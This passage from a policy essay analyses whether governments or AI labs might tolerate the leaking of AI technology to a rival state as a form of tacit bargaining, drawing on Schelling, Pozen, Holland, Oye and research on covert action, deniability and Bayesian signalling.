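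Checking whether the government punishes leakers in less public ways helps somewhat to tell the two apart. Quiet discipline inside an agency causes much less public trouble than a trial, so a government held back mainly by bad publicity should use it more often. Pozen found that such discipline was also rare. Sagar answered that it can provoke similar protests, but that seems unlikely to explain why some agencies have no record of a single case.

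Pozen therefore better explains why senior officials go unpunished for partly authorized disclosures, while Sagar better explains what happens after a very damaging leak. The government court-martialled Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and charged Edward Snowden over his disclosures about the National Security Agency. It could act against both without undermining its own ability to plant stories in the press.

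### From "does not" to "will not"

An owner's failure to stop a leak does not by itself show that the owner tolerates it. The owner may be unable to stop the leak, or may never have got round to it. Pozen and Sagar argued about this problem.

Political scientists have met the same problem in Latin American cities, where officials often leave squatters and street vendors alone. In *Voting for Forbearance* (2015), Alisha Holland calls government leniency "forbearance", rather than weakness, when the state has the capacity to enforce the law, chooses not to, and could reverse that choice. Her clear example is President Obama's decision in 2012 to stop deporting young people who had come to the US illegally as children, even though the immigration authorities had the money and staff to deport them.

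Few cases are so clear, because capacity is partly a choice. Holland notes that governments can avoid enforcing a law by withdrawing resources. A lab could likewise keep its security team too small to catch anyone and then truthfully say that the team had done its best. To tell whether the inability is genuine, one has to ask who set the team's budget and what they knew at the time.

In *Forbearance*, Holland (2016) offers several methods for distinguishing politicians who cannot enforce a law from those who will not. Some kinds of evidence from this research and Pozen's would also be useful for technology leaks.

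One test is whether the failures are selective. According to Holland, a state that lacks staff and money enforces the law weakly against everyone, while a state that chooses not to enforce it can spare some offenders and pursue others. The comparison has to be between failures about equally hard to prevent. A lab that keeps out criminals but not foreign intelligence services is not being selective, because intelligence services are much harder to keep out. It would be more suspicious if a lab closed a hole that one foreign service was using and left open a similar hole that another was using.

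Timing can also help distinguish the two. Holland cites research by Min and Golden on the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where electricity losses rose sharply before elections and were concentrated among wealthy landowners. If the state were simply unable to prevent the losses, they would not normally follow the election calendar. Similarly, if an owner guards its technology well when it is ahead of a rival but badly when it wants something from that rival, there is reason to suspect that it tolerates the leaks.

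A change that makes a leak easier to stop also helps tell a tolerated leak from an unwanted one, because an owner that was held back by the difficulty should then act. This is why the 1980 law on classified evidence is among Pozen's better pieces of evidence. If a government offered to pay for a lab's security and lend it staff, and the lab refused, inability would be a much less convincing excuse. The refusal still wouldn't prove toleration, since the lab might dislike official interference or fear delays.

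The most direct method is to follow a single warning through the organisation. Bozçağa and Holland, in *Enforcement Process Tracing*, tracked decisions about squatters in Colombia and building permits in Turkey from one office to the next to see where enforcement stopped. Pozen mentions FBI files that allow something similar for leaks. The FBI had dropped a number of investigations because the agency that suffered the leak did not cooperate, which is quite different from completing an investigation and finding nobody. For a lab, the equivalent would be records of who received a warning, what the repair would have cost, and why somebody decided against it.

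Unused powers are only weak evidence of toleration, because a negligent owner leaves powers unused too. Organisations often fail to take sensible, affordable measures, usually because the people in charge are busy with something else. To show toleration rather than negligence, an accuser needs evidence that the owner knew about the leak itself and that the expected gain affected its decision not to act. This evidence will usually have to come from internal documents or from people who were present when the decision was made.

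### Leaks to the press and leaks to a rival

Pozen's theory does not easily extend to technology that reaches a rival power. He left espionage out of his study, and the government has been fairly strict with officials who talk to foreign agents, though it is very lenient with those who talk to reporters. Pozen notes in passing that most prosecutions under the Espionage Act have been for passing secrets to foreign powers, and he cites a Senate study that found the government took spying much more seriously than leaks to the press.

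When a leak goes to the press, the government can see what got out and respond. A rival that steals technology will normally keep quiet about it, so the owner may do nothing because it does not know. The lack of a prosecution is also weaker evidence of tolerance when the thief is an intelligence officer in another country, whom the owner's government cannot arrest. For leaks to a rival, a more useful sign is whether the owner closed the security hole after finding it.

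The owner's possible gain also differs. A planted story works by influencing what people believe, so it loses much of its value if everyone can see who planted it, while leaked technology works whether or not the rival knows that the owner let it go. An owner that only wanted its rival to have some method would therefore not need other thefts to hide that intent from the rival, though it might want to hide it from its own public or its allies.

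Pleaks probably have a counterpart in AI labs. A researcher whose manager has vaguely encouraged openness may explain a little too much to a friend at a competing lab, and neither of them could be certain whether the company had allowed it. Algorithmic secrets are more likely to leak this way than model weights.

Leniency towards the press is also easier to reverse. A president who has ignored leaks for years can start prosecuting new ones at any time, and most single leaks reveal only a few facts. An owner that tolerates distillation, or a spy who sends out a little at a time, can also cut off the supply when it stops being useful. But an owner that lets a rival copy a model's weights cannot get them back, so it would have to be much surer of the advantage first.

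## Tacit bargaining, and whether a leak can be part of it

An owner that lets a rival take its technology might hope for something in return. The rival might make concessions in another dispute or guard its own secrets less carefully. Neither side could easily admit to such an arrangement, so they would have to reach it by tacit bargaining, in which each side's actions take the place of stated terms. Most of the theory of tacit bargaining dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union needed limits that they could not or would not negotiate.

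### How rivals can agree without speaking

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the standard account of tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He defined it as bargaining "in which communication is incomplete or impossible". Rivals use it when they can't negotiate, refuse to, or wouldn't trust each other's promises. He was thinking mainly of wars, but also of drivers jockeying in a traffic jam and neighbours who are not on speaking terms.

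Schelling started with people who want the same thing. He asked a small group where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place and could not get in touch. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. The group lived around New Haven, and people from elsewhere might have picked another place. He called such an answer a focal point, an option each person picks because they expect the other to expect it.

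Focal points also work when people want different things. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders who cannot talk to each other must each choose a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Both want as much land as possible, but neither wants a battle. Their troops will fight if the lines overlap, or if the lines leave a gap that both sides rush to fill. The map shows some houses, several roads and one river.

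Twenty-eight of the people who tried this drew their line exactly along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. Schelling counted 56 possible pairs of opponents among these fifteen, and only one would have avoided a battle.

The river might leave one commander with much worse land. He has no way to ask for a fairer line, and if he draws one himself he gets a battle. In Schelling's experiments, the person who did worse under the obvious solution often accepted it because they knew the other person would expect them to. Tacit bargains therefore tend to settle on obvious terms, which may be unfair.

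### Why "none" holds better than "some"

The commanders could have used a road as the boundary, but there were several roads and only one river. Schelling concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because neither side can guess which of many similar options the other has in mind.

Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other. They could in theory have settled on using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have suited one side better than a complete ban did. But enemies who are not talking cannot settle how much gas is allowed, where and against whom, and a complete ban avoids those questions. Schelling saw the same pattern in Korea, where both sides could recognise the line between nuclear and other weapons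 but would have struggled to recognise a limit on the size of nuclear bombs.

This also explains why a small breach can do so much damage. A negotiator who lowers his demand from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there. If he goes to 49%, Schelling wrote, the other side will assume he will keep sliding, since there is no obvious place to stop below half.

Schelling (2005) applied these ideas to weapons in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960. He suggested that one side could make a proposal by doing something, or by refraining from it, and continue only as long as the other side did likewise. By 1960 the superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, and he thought each held back partly because the other would resume testing in response. He expected a complete halt to last longer than one that allowed some tests. The halt lasted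 nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

That year Schelling and Morton Halperin brought the new thinking together in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) ranks as the most important book on the subject. They treated unsigned, matched restraint as a form of arms control alongside treaties. Neither requires the two sides to like or trust each other, and Schelling thought that admitting they didn't might help them understand each other better.

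Schelling mentions leaks only in passing in his 1960 essay. He noted that governments communicate partly through leaks, and that ancient despots sometimes exchanged spies so that each would get reliable news of the other. In both cases, the information is about what a government is doing or intends. Schelling did not suggest that a state might let its enemy steal a weapon in the hope of a favour.

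### How tacit bargaining compares with the alternatives

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared three ways for a state to slow an arms race. It can act unilaterally, changing its own forces in the hope that this alone makes the race less intense. It can also bargain tacitly, by making a move meant to prompt a matching one from its rival, or it can negotiate.

Unilateral action does not require a response from the rival, but its effect may be hard to predict. Suppose a state builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10% less effective. Downs and colleagues pointed out that the rival might build fewer weapons, because each now achieves less, or more weapons, because it needs more to do the same job.

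Negotiation takes longer and may fail, but it lets both sides write down what counts as a violation and arrange to check. In tacit bargaining, they can communicate such terms only through their actions. Schelling imagined the United States putting more of its missiles on submarines, on the theory that forces that can survive an attack make both sides less tempted to strike first. The Soviet Union might see only more missiles. It could not know that the Americans wanted it to make a similar change, or that they would stop if it did not.

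Downs and colleagues examined four problems that complicate all three strategies. A rival may misrepresent its aims or forces, intelligence about its actions may be poor, and even an accurate report can be interpreted in more than one way. A government may also not fully control the people who carry out its policy.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, put most of this under two headings, recognition and control. A state that wants to answer restraint with restraint has to recognize when the other side is holding back, then get its own officials, armed forces and companies to respond. Both are difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of principles for détente in the 1970s but still disagreed about what would violate it. Oye also noted that arms manufacturers resist the cancellation of a weapon even when the rival has just cancelled one.

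In a follow-up, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987), Downs and Rocke used computer simulations to study how much a biased view of the rival hinders tacit bargaining. One simulated rival was willing to cooperate but cautious, and answered each friendly gesture with a smaller one.

Suppose two states each add 100 missiles a year, and one cuts its increase to 60. A cautious rival makes half that cut and adds 80. If the first state overestimates its rival's building by 25%, it sees 100 new missiles and concludes that the rival ignored its cut. Downs and Rocke included a bias in their simulations because they thought it historically naive to assume less. They wrote that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining "almost impossible".

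### How one mistake breaks a tit-for-tat exchange

The simplest way to reward restraint and punish its absence is tit for tat, which means holding back at first and then copying the other side's last move. Oye reports that it does better than the alternatives when each side can reliably see what the other has done, but a single mistake is enough to make it fail.

Suppose states A and B have stopped raiding each other's AI labs, and both play tit for tat. In round 2, a criminal gang copies code from a lab in A, and A's investigators wrongly blame B.

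| Round | What A does | What B does | What A believes B did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | Held back |
| 2 | Holds back | Holds back | Raided (wrong) |
| 3 | Raids | Holds back | Held back |
| 4 | Holds back | Raids | Raided |
| 5 | Raids | Holds back | Held back |
| 6 | Holds back | Raids | Raided |

In round 3, A raids B in retaliation for something B never did. B sees an unprovoked attack and answers it in round 4, when A is already holding back again. From then on they take turns raiding each other, and each has good reason to think it is only responding to the other.

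Suppose each state gets 3 from a round of mutual restraint and 1 from a round in which both raid, while a lone raider gets 5 and its victim 0. The mistake cuts each state's average from 3 to 2.5 per round. A second mistake can cut it to 1. If A also misreads B's restraint in round 5, both states raid in round 6 and, under tit for tat, keep raiding until one of them makes another mistake.

Even rare errors eventually ruin the arrangement. If each state misreads 5% of the other's moves, the share of moves in which they hold back falls from 100% to about 56% within twenty rounds, and then towards 50%. A lower error rate slows the decline, but the share still ends up at 50%.

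*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses two ways to repair tit for tat. A generous player lets some violations pass, and a contrite one accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. Contrition helps when a state knows it was at fault, for instance because one of its contractors ignored orders. It would not help A in the table, because A thinks B started it. Generosity would help, but a rival can exploit it. With these payoffs, a rival can profit by raiding every other round if it expects forgiveness more than one time in three.

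Computer break-ins are poorly suited to tacit bargaining. The victim may not discover a theft for years, if ever, and may blame the wrong state when it does. The rounds of a real exchange would also overlap, so one state might be responding to a theft from two years ago while its rival was looking at what that state did last week.

### Five conditions for a move

Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that shows what a good move might look like. The United States would build 400 small missiles and temporarily halve its other nuclear forces. Half the missile submarines would go to the Antarctic, half the bombers would go into storage, and engineers would pile 20 metres of earth on half the older missile silos. Washington would then invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks, and would make the cut permanent if it did.

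Together, these works imply five conditions for an act to count as a move in tacit bargaining, though none of them contains the list in this form. Garwin's cut meets all five, with some help from the spoken invitation.

| Condition | Where it comes from | How Garwin's cut meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival notices the act | Oye on recognition, Downs and colleagues on poor intelligence | Satellites could see the earth on the silos |
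| It stands out from ordinary conduct | Schelling on conspicuous limits | No state normally buries half its missiles |
| The rival can guess what the other side wants in return | Schelling on the submarines | The invitation asks for the same cut |
| The state can adjust the act in steps or take it back | Schelling on restraint that lasts only while matched | Engineers can dig the silos out again |
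| The rival can reply in kind | Oye on answering like with like | The Soviet Union also had silos, bombers and submarines |

Standing out and going in steps are somewhat in tension, because steps are matters of degree. States can reduce the tension by choosing steps that each have an obvious stopping place, such as half.

### Does weak lab security qualify?

A rival could certainly notice that the labs' security is weak. Its spies find out when they try to get in, and in late 2026 it could also read about the weakness in the Financial Times or in Anthropic's risk report.

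Weak security does not stand out, however. Schelling allowed that failing to act can be a proposal, but a rival will read it that way only if the rival expected action. Nobody expected the labs to be able to stop China from stealing their capabilities in 2026. Their security had been weak for years before anyone could have meant it as a signal, and they had ordinary commercial reasons to leave it weak.

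The leading labs have, if anything, been getting slightly more secure, which also counts against reading their weak security as tacit sharing. To a rival, they would look like companies trying and failing to keep it out.

A lab could make its weakness stand out, for example by reaching SL4 and then dropping one important barrier for no apparent reason. It could also publish its weights for anyone to download, which is as clear and all-or-nothing as "no gas", but that would be an open release rather than a leak.

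The rival would find it hardest to work out what the Americans wanted in return. If Chinese officials concluded that Washington was letting them have a model, they might think it wanted them to stop distilling other models, share their safety research, leave Taiwan alone or keep their hackers out of American power stations. They couldn't tell which from an unpatched server. Schelling's submarines raise a similar problem, although a country could explain its submarines in public.

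Official condemnation of theft would not necessarily undermine the message. Schelling observed that the superpowers might both avoid nuclear weapons in a limited war while publicly denying that such a war could stay non-nuclear. Their actions would count for more than their statements because the restraint would be obvious, and its only plausible meaning would be that each side would hold back if the other did.

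The content of a leak might hint at the owner's intent. If a rival received only methods for keeping models under control, it could reasonably guess that the owner wanted it to use them. But if the rival uses them because they make its own models safer, it is not giving anything back, so the two sides have not struck a bargain, even if the owner is pleased with the result.

### A stolen file cannot be taken back

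Restraint works as an offer because a state can end it. The superpowers could resume nuclear tests at any time, and each knew it. A lab cannot take back stolen weights, so a rival that has them has no reason to give anything in return.

Oye takes a way around this type of problem from Schelling and the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If two states do not trust each other enough to exchange thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil, they can divide the deal into many small payments and deliveries. A state that cheats then gains one delivery and loses the rest.

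A continuing leak could work in the same way. Suppose the rival gains 10 from each new delivery and loses 4 by doing the favour the owner wants. If it does the favour each time, it gains 6 per delivery, but if it stops, it gains 10 once and nothing afterwards. The rival does better to cooperate if, as long as it does so, each delivery has more than a 40% chance of being followed by another. If the leak is a single file, the rival has no later delivery to lose, so it keeps the 10 and does nothing in return.

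Distillation fits this pattern best, because a lab can restore access as well as cut it off. Theft might also fit if the thief has to come back for every new model. In either case, the rival would have to realise that the supply depended on its behaviour. If a lab blocks 10,000 accounts the week after a naval incident, China will probably think the lab has improved its fraud detection.

Dividing a transfer into steps also works only if no single step changes what both sides can do afterwards. Oye makes this a requirement for cooperation through repetition, and gives a surprise attack as a case where it fails. A thief who stole a model that can do most of AI research might not need another delivery, whereas stealing last year's chatbot would leave the next round much as it was.

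### What could a rival give in return?

The simplest way for China to reciprocate would be to leave its own labs unguarded, but this might not be worth much to the United States. DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of its main models, so a tolerated theft would give American labs something they could already download. Unpublished training methods would be more interesting, particularly ones that get good results from few chips, but the side that is behind will usually have less to leak.

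China could reciprocate with something else, such as restraint in another area. Schelling doubted that this would work without talks. He thought two states that each chose their own restrictions on nuclear tests would be unlikely to arrive at restraints that were different but "equivalent". Trading a stolen model for fewer naval patrols without talks would be much harder.

Ordinary weak security therefore clearly meets only one of the five conditions, that a rival can notice it. A lab could meet another by controlling access to its models for distillation. A leak that met all five would need so many supporting signals that it would be close to an openly negotiated deal, and the two governments might find it easier to talk directly.

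### Companies set the security, and states do the bargaining

This section has so far treated each side as a single actor, as Schelling's puzzles do. But in the United States, private companies decide how well to protect their models. Anthropic, for example, chose for itself which attackers its safeguards should stop. A company cannot lift export controls or promise anything about Taiwan, and if China offered a concession in return for a leak, the government would receive it while the company bore the loss.

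A president who wanted to use a leak as a bargaining move would need a company's help, or at least its neglect. Officials could ask a lab to leave a security hole open, but they would then have to tell people who might object or reveal the request. They could also keep quiet about a hole they had found and hope the lab's engineers did not fix it. If the engineers did fix it, China might mistake this for a change of policy in Washington.

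Reversing the move would be just as awkward. Suppose Washington wanted to show its displeasure by having three labs shut out Chinese spies within a month. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three would succeed would be only about 51%. If one failed, China would lose access to two labs but not the third, and would have to guess whether Washington intended a partial warning or the third lab was late with a software update.

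There is a similar gap on the Chinese side. Companies do the distilling, with or without the government's help. A Chinese start-up that copies an American company's model cannot change Chinese foreign policy, and its government may not know the details. The two governments could therefore go years without realising that the copying was supposed to be part of a bargain.

Schelling thought it was too much to ask a huge defence bureaucracy and a divided Congress to send a suspicious enemy one consistent message, although he added that it was worth trying. A message sent through leaks from AI labs would also involve several companies, each with its own commercial reasons for what it does.

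### Two states that decline to escalate

The idea is much more plausible if the moves are governments' own actions. Suppose American investigators catch a Chinese intelligence team copying code from a lab. Washington could bring charges, impose sanctions, expel diplomats or damage the computers the team used. Instead it removes the intruders, helps the lab fix the security flaw and does nothing more. Some months later, China catches an American team in one of its labs and responds the same way.

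This meets the five conditions far better. Each government knows what its own spies did and can see that the expected punishment never came. The lack of a response stands out if the theft was serious and earlier thefts did lead to charges. Each can easily guess that the other wants the same treatment for its own spies. Either can start retaliating at any time, mildly or severely. Both have spies to catch, so each can reply in kind, even though one has better technology to steal.

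States could also settle on a fairly natural line between copying and sabotage. They could tolerate theft but treat any damage to their own models or computers as grounds for retaliation. "No sabotage" is a simple rule, as "no gas" was. Schelling wondered in 1960 whether the superpowers would develop a tradition of leaving each other's spy satellites alone, and they later did.

In this version, the two governments are bargaining over how to respond to theft, and some theft continues as a result. They are not offering each other the stolen technology, so neither has to want the other to have its models or persuade a company to leave its security weak.

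This restraint might still not be bargaining. Oye passes on advice from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, to check whether either state had anything to gain by cheating before working out how they overcame the temptation. Washington may hold back because charges against officers in China achieve little, or because an investigation would embarrass the lab. If so, it would hold back whatever China did. But if one side retaliates, the other answers in kind, and both later return to their earlier restraint, each was probably responding to the other all along.

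Copying is also hard to distinguish from sabotage in practice. An intruder who can read a lab's training code can often change it too. A lab that discovers an intruder may not know for weeks whether anybody has tampered with its model, and its government may have to decide on a response before then. If the government wrongly assumes sabotage and retaliates, the two states could end up taking turns as in the table.

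Better security would make such an arrangement easier to keep. If labs kept out criminals and most routine state operations, the governments would have fewer incidents to misread and fewer suspects for each. They could still choose not to escalate over the thefts that succeeded.

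## Deniability, and what it does to the message

A government that let a rival take its AI technology as part of a bargain would want the rival to realise that this was deliberate, but would usually want everyone else to think it was not. For that it would need deniability, which is the ability to have a particular audience see a deliberate act as unintentional.

Most research on deniable acts is about secret wars and coups, where the usual question is who was responsible. With a leak, everyone may know whose technology it was and who took it, so the argument is about intent, which is easier to deny. *Communication and deniability*, a psychological study of how people react to denials, notes that speakers can always claim to know their own past intentions better than anyone else. A lab's managers can say they were going to repair a vulnerable server the following week, and nobody can check.

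### Four audiences

In the United States, the most important audience is voters and their representatives in Congress. If the president openly gave a frontier model to China, Congress would hold hearings and probably try to forbid it by law. The transfer might also need an export licence, whereas a leak needs neither a licence nor a vote in Congress.

Doing nothing about a leak might also avoid rules that apply to more active schemes. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) recounts how Congress, after major inquiries into the CIA, required presidents to report covert actions in a document called a finding. Officials who asked a lab to leave a security hole open for China would arguably be carrying out a covert action, and a finding would put it on record. If they only ignored a warning about the hole, it would be harder to say what they should have reported.

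Allies would object to an open transfer too, especially those that have restricted their own chip exports to China at Washington's request. They might also ask for the same model. An act that a government never admits sets a weaker precedent. According to Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, the legal scholar Alexandra Perina has argued that such acts cannot count as the state practice from which customary international law develops.

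A president might also want to deceive the government's own agencies, because officials who have spent years trying to stop Chinese spies could resign or go to the press. But agencies that don't know about the plan will keep trying to stop the leak, and the FBI might arrest the engineer the president was relying on.

A government needs a weaker kind of deniability with the rival. It wants the rival to know that it allowed the leak but be unable to prove it. If the government never admits that it allowed the leak, the rival cannot accuse it of breaking a promise when the leak stops. But a rival that believes the leak was an accident has no reason to offer anything in return.

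### Acts that both rivals see and neither admits

States have kept up similar pretences about things much harder to hide than a leak. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air and operate anti-aircraft defences. US intelligence soon noticed, and by early 1952 it had reported a "de facto air war" between Soviet and United Nations forces, with as many as 30,000 Russians involved, according to Winter-Levy. The US government kept this secret until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

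Carson, in *Secret Wars*, attributes this silence to both governments' fear of a larger war. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down their airmen, they might have demanded retaliation that President Truman did not want. The Soviets' effort to stay hidden also gave Washington some evidence that Moscow wanted to keep the war small. Carson calls this collusion, by which he mostly means tacit cooperation. He argues that refusing to admit an intervention can help even after newspapers have reported it, because the refusal shows that the intervening state is still trying to avoid an open confrontation.

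Carson's evidence comes from archives and covers wars from Spain in the 1930s to Afghanistan in the 1980s, with a shorter look at Iraq. His theory correctly explains both the outcome and the reasons for it in 12 of 16 interventions, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), in which three political scientists reviewed the book. One of them, Dan Reiter, warned that the records are incomplete, probably most of all for small interventions and those by authoritarian governments. Another, Jessica Weeks, found only one major case in which a democracy intervened covertly without also acting openly. She thought democratic leaders had more to fear from exposure, because voters might feel that the leader had bypassed the usual checks even if they liked the policy.

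This research gives some support to the idea that Washington and Beijing could each catch the other's spies and quietly decline to retaliate. Both would know about the theft, and both might prefer that their hawks did not. The research gives much less support to the idea that a leak could serve as an offer. Washington knew that the 30,000 Russians in Korea were there deliberately, but a Chinese official who found an unpatched server would have to wonder whether it had been left that way by accident.

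Collusion may also depend on moderate stakes. John Schuessler, the third reviewer, pointed out that Carson's cases were conflicts the great powers could tolerate losing, and he did not expect the same behaviour in a war over Taiwan. If the two governments come to believe that AI will decide which of them dominates the century, they may find it hard to stay quiet about a major theft.

### When the denial fools nobody

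Cormac and Aldrich go further than Carson and argue that deniable operations have often not been very secret. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as those that outsiders could not trace to their sponsor and that the government could plausibly disclaim. Cormac and Aldrich think this definition confuses whether people can see who is behind an act with whether the government admits it.

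In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. An operation was untraceable if nobody could prove Britain's involvement and, ideally, nobody would even suspect it. It was deniable if there was arguable evidence of British involvement but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain was then secretly fighting Egyptian-backed interests in Yemen, and President Nasser knew enough about the operation to send the people running it a Christmas card.

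A leak meant as a message would have to be deniable in this British sense, because an untraceable leak would carry no message. Even visible operations can fail to convey a message. Britain also sent special forces on raids against Indonesia, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not have the deterrent effect Britain intended.

Cormac and Aldrich rely on historical cases, mostly American, British and Russian. They acknowledge that some operations may be missing from the record because they stayed truly secret. Their cases are enough to refute the idea that covert action must be plausibly deniable to work, but not enough to estimate how often operations that are open secrets succeed.

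Another reason for caution about applying their argument to AI is that in several of their cases, people at home liked what they thought the government was doing. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance. A denial would have taken pressure off the Soviet Union and exposed him to criticism at home for not matching words with deeds, so he could let both the Soviets and the British public believe the same thing. By contrast, a president who hinted at letting China copy American AI would please the Chinese but anger Congress.

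### Why a driver hints at a bribe

People face a similar problem in conversation. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee describe a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but does not know whether the officer is honest. He can accept the ticket, offer money outright, or say something like "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here".

Suppose the ticket costs $200, the bribe $50 and an arrest for bribery $2,000, and half of all officers are honest. The driver's average cost is then:

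| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers money outright | $50 | $2,000 | $1,025 |
| Hints | $50 | $200 | $125 |

The hint works because a corrupt officer will act on it and an honest one will not. Both may understand it equally well, but the honest officer would have to prove in court that it was a bribe and would risk a complaint of false arrest. Pinker and colleagues show that hinting would never be the best choice if both kinds of officer were equally likely to act on any given remark and that likelihood rose steadily with its directness. In that case, with the costs above, the driver should say nothing if more than about 8% of officers are honest and offer the money outright if fewer are.

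Pinker and colleagues also ask why people hint when the meaning is obvious. Their answer involves common knowledge, in which each person knows something, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that, and so on. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both probably know what he meant. But Sally may think that Harry thinks she is naive, and Harry may think that Sally thinks he is dense. They can therefore carry on as friends, which they could not do if he had asked her outright to have sex with him.

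Their paper makes predictions about how people will judge direct and indirect remarks but reports no experiments. Governments have intelligence agencies and lawyers to work out what a rival meant, so they may behave differently from two people in an awkward conversation. Still, the paper gives a plausible reason why two governments might tolerate an arrangement they both understand as long as neither mentions it. If an American official admitted the arrangement, the president would have to defend it or end it.

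### What a rival can infer from weak security

Weak security signals an intent to share capabilities less clearly than a hint about a bribe signals a bribe, because it is mostly evidence that a lab has weak security. A rival can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should infer about the lab's intent.

The rule is a way to update a belief given new evidence. You start with how likely the belief seemed before, then compare how often the evidence would turn up if the belief were true with how often it would if the belief were false. Evidence that is about equally common either way should hardly change anyone's mind.

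Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that an American lab's security is weak on purpose, because Washington wants China to get in. In 1,000 such situations, the Americans would want a leak in 50, and security would be weak in all of them. It would also be weak in 90% of the other 950, or 855, because good security is expensive and slows the lab down.

She now confirms that security is weak. That leaves 905 situations, and the weakness is deliberate in 50 of them:

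50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%

Her spying has raised the probability that the weakness is deliberate by half a percentage point. Unwanted weakness is so common that it hides the deliberate kind almost perfectly, much as Pozen thought ordinary leaks hide planted ones.

An American government that wanted the analyst to understand would need to give her a clearer sign. Perhaps a lab removes an important barrier a week after the two presidents meet. Suppose there is an 80% chance of seeing this if the leak is deliberate, and a 10% chance if it is not, since labs also remove barriers for dull reasons. Of the original 1,000 situations, she would see the sign in 40 of the deliberate ones and 95 of the others:

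40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

This is a large change for one piece of evidence. But if newspapers report that the barrier is gone, a suspicious senator who started at 5% will reach 30% too.

### Critics at home can do the same calculation

The problem is easier to see in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

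odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if deliberate / chance if not)

For the clearer sign, the last term is 80% divided by 10%, or 8, so the odds go from 1:19 to 8:19. Everyone who sees the sign and interprets it the same way multiplies their odds by 8, so if the analyst and the senator started with the same belief, they end with the same one, however clever the sign is.

A leak can therefore look deliberate to the rival and accidental to observers at home only if the two sides have different evidence or started with different beliefs. Evidence here includes background knowledge that leads one side to interpret the same event differently. The table shows how much the starting belief matters. Its last column assumes a second sign, as strong as the first and independent of it.

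| Belief at the start | After seeing weak security | After one clearer sign | After two clearer signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 22% | 67% | 94% |

If Chinese officials initially saw a 20% chance that the leak was deliberate, and American critics saw a 1% chance, one public sign might be enough to make the officials think it probably was deliberate, while the critics would still think it very probably was not. Chinese officials might well start with a higher estimate, because they are used to companies that do what the government wants. But a president's opponents at home may also be quick to suspect a deliberate leak, and a government cannot choose either group's initial beliefs.

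Chinese officials also have to consider that a deliberate leak might be a trap. The Americans could have tampered with the model, or left the security hole open to monitor who used it. Evidence that the leak was deliberate makes both a trap and friendly sharing more likely, so an analyst who sees a 30% chance that it was deliberate should put the chance that it was friendly below 30%.

Pinker's driver escapes a similar difficulty because the two officers need different amounts of proof before they act. A government might hope for the same difference, since a prosecutor would need to be nearly certain before charging an official over a leak, and 30% is far too low.

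Congress, however, can hold hearings on much weaker evidence than a court would accept, and the rival may need stronger evidence than Congress does. In the earlier example of a continuing leak, the rival gave up 40% of the value of each delivery to do the favour. If the favour keeps the supply going only when the leak is deliberate, the rival should want at least a 40% chance that it is. An analyst who started at 5% would not reach 40% after one clear sign. Two would take her to 77%, but they would take the senator to 77% as well.

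### Evidence that only the rival sees

The more promising solution is to give the rival evidence that the public doesn't see, which is possible because a thief sees things that the public does not. For example, an intruder in a lab's network might read the security team's messages and learn that the team noticed him three weeks ago and that an official told them to leave him alone.

Critics at home would not know about an order to leave the intruder in place, so their estimate of the chance that the Americans want the leak would stay near 5%. The intruder's superiors would treat the order as serious evidence that the leak is wanted, though investigators often leave a spy in place to watch him. If such an order is ten times as likely when the Americans want the leak as when they do not, an analyst who started at 5% should raise that to about 34%. But the security team also knows about the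 order, and one unhappy engineer could give the senator the same evidence.

Some research examines whether rivals can read such private signs. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo use the American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan to argue that states can send believable messages through covert action. According to Cormac and Aldrich, each superpower judged the other's commitment in Angola partly by changes in how much secret aid the other sent.

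One reason Carson and Yarhi-Milo give is that a leader who takes political risks at home must be serious. This might apply to a leak, since few presidents would risk their careers over one without a serious purpose. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, replied that a leader who hides an operation from voters may be the one most likely to back down if the voters find out. She also asked how the target would know that a covert act was a message at all, given that states have so many other reasons for secrecy. This question is harder to answer for a leak, because it may result from a security flaw that nobody fixed rather than from any act.

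The results of a bargain may become public even if the sign stays private. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people can suspect a secret policy without direct evidence of it. If a government gets something it wanted without visibly doing anything to bring it about, people will wonder how that happened.

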